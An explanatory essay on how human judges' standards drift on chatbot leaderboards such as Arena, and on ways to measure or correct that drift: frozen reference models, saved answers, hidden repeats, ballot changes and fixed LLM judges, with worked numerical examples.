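Drift in professional marking can be very small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a study, published in 2019, of marking in one large programme over time. Essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' final scores was less than one point, on tests with score ranges of 432–582 points. Measurement Inc. sells test scoring, so it has a reason to publicise good news, but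 the result is plausible for trained markers who follow a written guide. Arena's visitors have no training or guide, and the rate at which they rejected unchanged pairs rose by about 18 percentage points in fifteen months.

Other programmes have had more trouble keeping marking standards comparable. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* found no general trend towards stricter or more lenient marking, but correcting for year-to-year differences in marking changed how the test classified students' writing proficiency.

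### Shared questions

Reusing questions, which testing specialists call linking, solves the different problem of telling whether this year's students scored lower than last year's because they know less or because the test was harder. If both groups answer 60% of the shared questions correctly, but this year's students answer only 50% of the new ones correctly, the groups are probably equally able and the new questions are probably harder. The organisation can then adjust the scores for the difficulty.

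To keep results comparable over time, each round of TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, combines new questions with "trend items" from earlier rounds (TIMSS, *Developing Achievement Instruments*, 2024). For the 2023 round, the organisers fitted the results together with those of 2019 (TIMSS, *Achievement Scaling Implementation*, 2024). Arena's ratings rely on the same idea when models that stay on the site for a long time connect old battles to new ones.

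Linking assumes that a shared question is equally hard both times. This is usually reasonable for multiple choice, but an essay question becomes harder if the markers become stricter. TIMSS's *Automated and Human Scoring* (2024) says that some written answers still vary too much for software to score reliably, and that accurate scoring is critical to comparing results across rounds. So linking works for human-marked questions only if something like trend scoring is used to check whether the marking has changed.

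An AI model that stays on a leaderboard for a year is a good link between earlier and later relative verdicts, if voters keep preferring the same answers. It can't by itself link absolute verdicts such as "both are bad", because those depend on voters' standards, which may have changed.

### Frozen references

Chen and colleagues propose using unchanged models to measure how far the standard has moved. To check whether one model has got worse, a platform would proceed as follows:

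1. Keep a set of frozen models on the site, so that the same visitors judge them in the same months, with the same ballot, as every other model.
2. Take all the pairs of frozen models that do not include the model under test. These are the reference pairs.
3. Estimate how much the rejection rate of the reference pairs has changed since the starting month, comparing each pair only with itself.
4. Subtract that change from the change in the rejection rate of the tested model's own pairs.

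In an invented example, voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in January and 22% in June, so the model seems to have become 7 points worse. Over the same months, rejections of the reference pairs rise from 18% to 24.5%, or 6.5 points, which leaves only 0.5 points of the model's increase unexplained. If each of the four percentages comes from 2,000 votes, the true difference between the two increases could be anywhere from about −3 to +4 points, so there is no good evidence that the model changed.

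The second step leaves the tested model out of the reference because including it would hide part of its decline. If the model really became 5 points worse and supplied a fifth of the reference votes, its decline alone would raise the reference by a point, and the platform would measure a decline of only 4 points.

Chen and colleagues tried the method on eighteen frozen models that had each received at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. Before the adjustment, seventeen of them seemed to be getting significantly worse, and a company watching its own model's ratings would have looked for a fault that didn't exist. The adjustment reduced the average trend from +1.40 percentage points a month to +0.19.

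This simple correction removes 86% of the apparent decline. Of the eighteen models, three still had a significant upward trend and one a significant downward trend, whereas chance would normally produce about one such result. Companies may have changed how they ran some of these four models, and voters may have turned against some models faster than others.

The correction removes whatever affects all the models equally, including harder prompts and a redesigned voting page. This helps a company that only wants to know whether its model is at fault, but a researcher studying whether people have become harder to please still has to rule out the other causes, as Chen and colleagues tried to do separately.

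### When the reference fails

The method assumes that judges' standards shift by the same amount for the tested model as for the reference. This assumption can fail when the two are judged on prompts in different languages. Rejections of unchanged pairs rose by 1.53 points a month on English prompts but by 3.75 on Korean ones. After six months, a platform that used English references to check a model with mostly Korean users would wrongly conclude that the model had become 13 points worse.

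Style could cause a similar error. If voters tire of emoji, a model that uses many of them will lose more votes than a plain reference model, and the difference will look like a fault in the model. A platform can guard against this by keeping reference models in several styles and languages and comparing each model with those most like it. However, dividing the comparisons this way leaves fewer votes in each group, so the margins of error grow.

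A reference's quality must also be close enough to the judges' threshold for a change in the threshold to affect the verdict. Under the verdict rule, a rise in the threshold from 5.5 to 6.5 changes the verdict on an answer of quality 6, but not on an answer of quality 3, which the judge rejects either way, or 9, which the judge accepts either way. If voters already reject a pair of models in 95% of battles, the rejection rate can rise by only 5 points however strict they become. Weak references were not yet a problem in the data to August 2024, where the monthly rise was 1.63 points for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest, but a chatbot from 2023 would be a poor reference today.

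Platforms therefore have to replace their references, and they can do it a few at a time, as TIMSS does with its questions. Each new reference has to be used alongside an old one for some months so that the platform can measure both against the same standard. Every replacement adds some error. If each one is off by about a point in a random direction, the total error after ten replacements will be about three points.

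Frozen models still receive new prompts, which may be harder for some models than for others, and a company can change how it runs the models. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest using saved prompt–answer pairs as a stricter alternative. The judge sees the same question and answer as earlier judges did, which rules out both problems and makes the method very similar to trend scoring.

Saved answers should be ones that won't go out of date. An answer that recommends the best phone of 2024 will be bad advice in 2027, and a judge could reject it then without having become stricter. The choice should also not depend on earlier verdicts, for the reason in Donoghue and Sgammato's table. If a platform saves only answers that people once accepted, judges will reject some of them the second time even if nobody's standards have changed.

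Ratings also depend on what else judges see. When speech researchers re-tested old Blizzard voices among modern ones, the same recordings scored a full point lower. A platform that mixes saved answers with the latest models' output will therefore measure the effect of the better answers along with any lasting change in its judges. It can separate the two by also showing some judges the saved answers on their own.

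Finally, the way judges decide can change even when a reference system's score stays steady. People's reasons for taking ELIZA for a human changed while its pass rate hardly did, so it helps to ask some judges to explain their decisions.

### Hidden repeats and noise

Researchers can use saved answers to see how a group's standard changes between periods. To check whether one person's standard changes within a single job, they can show that person the same item twice without saying so. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of how often the phrase "rather than" appears in papers on language technology. Two of the researchers marked 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing the source of each.

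The two annotators worked in two batches, and in each batch forty early items came back later under new labels. The first annotator gave the same verdict on 61 of the 80 repeats and the second on 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second switched to it twice and never away from it.

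On this evidence, neither annotator had drifted much. But the second annotator called 5.6% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was judged on a different day. The hidden repeats could not detect this jump because both showings of an item were in the same batch. The jump may be partly due to chance, since the two batches contained different sentences. Repeating some items from the first batch in the second would have helped to show whether the annotator's standard had changed.

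The first annotator felt increasingly annoyed by the phrase as the work went on, but their overall rate of "annoying" verdicts stayed level across the 1,000 items. People's impressions of their own drift evidently can't replace measuring it.

People also change their answers for no lasting reason. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) re-examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. They found 683 cases of one person rating two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of those cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated a reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

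This person's standards for greetings probably hadn't drifted. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", in which someone with no real opinion gives a score because the form requires one. Another 14 involved content that a person could reasonably judge in different ways. One rater scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers selected the 44 cases for their large differences, so the cases don't represent repeated ratings in general, but they do show that a large change in one person's score can be noise.

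The best way to tell noise from drift is to check which direction verdicts change. Suppose the same people judge 200 saved answers twice, six months apart, and change their verdicts on 40. Noise would move those verdicts in both directions, while drift would move more of them in one.

| Accepted, then rejected | Rejected, then accepted | Change in rejection rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
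| 20 | 20 | None | Noise |
| 32 | 8 | +12 points | Drift, plus some noise |

The judges agree with their earlier judgments 80% of the time in both rows, so the agreement rate alone would not distinguish one row from the other. If noise were the only cause, a split as uneven as 32 to 8 would occur less than once in 5,000 trials.

In a large set of votes, random changes of mind mostly cancel out, so noise is less of a problem for a leaderboard than drift is. But inconsistent people can also differ from others in their average verdict. In a second dataset, of ratings of how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A platform that starts filtering out inconsistent judges may therefore change its standard immediately,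 through composition change, and should run the old and new rules side by side for a while.

### Better ballots and better records

Part of the difficulty with Arena's votes is that a visitor who clicks "both are bad" can't also say which answer was better. Chen and colleagues recommend always asking which answer is better, and asking separately whether the answers are acceptable. A judge whose threshold for acceptable quality is 6.5, shown answers of quality 6 and 5, would then record that the first is better and that neither is acceptable.

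Every battle would then stay in the count of wins, so stricter judges could no longer move the ranking by rejecting both answers to the hardest questions. Visitors would have to click once or twice more, and some would leave instead. A platform could ask only a random tenth of visitors the second question and still get a large sample.

Chen and colleagues also argue that every absolute label needs a date, especially if developers train models on it. If people accept a certain kind of answer 80% of the time in 2023 and 65% in 2024, a model trained on equal numbers of labels from both years will learn an acceptance rate of 72.5%, which was true in neither year. If the labels have dates, developers can use only the recent ones or adjust the older ones. Recording the wording of the question and a code for the judge is also useful, since a different wording or judge can change the verdict.

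A platform with frozen references can publish two scores, one by today's standard and one by a fixed standard. In the earlier example, rejections of the reference pairs rose by 6.5 percentage points between January and June. If a company's January model had a rejection rate of 20% and its new model has the same rate in June, its customers are no more satisfied, but the new model's rate would be 13.5% by January's standard, a clear improvement.

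Simple subtraction can give very good models a negative rejection rate. For example, it would adjust a rate of 4% to −2.5%. Working with odds avoids this. The reference pairs' odds of rejection rose by a factor of 1.48, and dividing the good model's odds by 1.48 gives an adjusted rate of 2.7%. For the model in the first example, whose rate went from 15% to 22%, the two methods give almost the same adjusted rate, 15.5% with subtraction and 16.0% with odds.

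### Drift worth keeping

Some drift reflects a real change in what people need and shouldn't be treated as error. If people now use chatbots for legal work that they once did themselves, they need better answers than when they were asking out of curiosity. Chen and colleagues accept that a current measure of satisfaction should reflect a real rise in needs. A company that looked only at its fixed-standard score could keep seeing good results while losing customers whose needs had risen.

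Most people would also want to keep drift that comes from closer scrutiny. If voters in 2026 check quotations that voters in 2023 took on trust, the later verdicts are more accurate, and adjusting them to the 2023 standard would undo that improvement. The Center for Assessment acknowledges that drift adjustments for exams usually aim to make two groups of markers comparable, and that it typically doesn't matter whether the adjustment moves from worse marking to better or the reverse.

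Irritation is harder to classify. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that people who read recent papers constantly meet the phrase "rather than", so both sensitised readers and readers new to the phrase are realistic. This weakens the case for discounting the extra annoyance of an annotator who has read hundreds of sentences containing it, though discounting seems reasonable because such an annotator is an unusual reader.

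Which standard to use depends on the decision. Someone choosing a chatbot this week needs scores based on current standards, because those scores describe how similar users react to it now. A developer checking whether last month's update broke something needs scores based on a fixed standard, as does anyone measuring progress over several years.

### LLM judges as a fixed standard

A more radical method is to replace the human judges with a language model whose weights are fixed. Boredom and exposure to better chatbots don't change its standard, so given the same instructions it will grade in much the same way five years later. It is also cheap enough to grade every answer. One purpose it serves well is detecting changes in human judges. If they reject a frozen model's answers more often over time, while a pinned LLM judge scores the model's new answers to the same prompts as highly as before,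 the human judges have probably changed.

A fixed LLM judge has a serious weakness as a general standard, because it stays the same while the systems it judges improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, using competition-level mathematics problems with known answers. They divided models into a weaker group of older or smaller models, which solved about 25% of the problems on the first attempt, and a stronger group, which solved about 45%. A judge saw one correct and one incorrect solution by the same model and had to pick the better one.

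Researchers trained nine judges, using three language models and three training methods. All nine judges trained on weaker models' solutions were worse at judging stronger models' solutions. Retraining on the stronger models' solutions helped every time, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the judges remained about as good at judging the weaker models' solutions. Most judges also did worse on problems that had not appeared in their training.

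Every problem had a known answer, so these were mistakes rather than differences in taste. The results cover only mathematics and fairly small judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them how quickly a leading model would become outdated as a judge of essays or business plans. Something similar has happened on Arena, though, where the model that had been labelling prompts missed about half of those that newer models labelled hard.

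Retraining a judge keeps it competent but gives up the fixed standard that was the reason for using it. The operator then needs both the old and new judges to grade the same saved answers. Donoghue and Sgammato make this point about automated exam scoring, where replacing a scoring program with an improved version raises the same issues as changing human markers. The operator may also be unable to choose when to change judges, because companies retire models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. A judge with published weights is safer in this respect.

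*LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) describes a further problem in evaluating search and question-answering systems. Researchers first show that an LLM judge agrees with people about existing systems. Developers then build similar judges into their own products, for example to re-rank search results or select training data. People confirm that the products get better, so the developers have done nothing wrong. But the new systems now produce output that the judge scores highly, and its agreement with people was measured on earlier systems that did not.

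Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top twenty results of one search engine, which would then get a perfect score whatever the quality of its results. She also argues that once the best systems satisfy everything a judge can check, it will score them all alike. She concludes that researchers need fresh human judgments of current systems in every round, since an agreement measured once goes out of date.

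Her paper is a short argument with no new experiment, and one step is open to question. She says that developers can't build human judgment into a system the way they can build in an LLM judge. But they can come fairly close by training a model to predict people's votes and then training their systems to score well with that model. Human judges do have the advantage that they change, so a system tuned to last year's voters may disappoint this year's, whereas one tuned to a pinned LLM judge will keep scoring well with it indefinitely.
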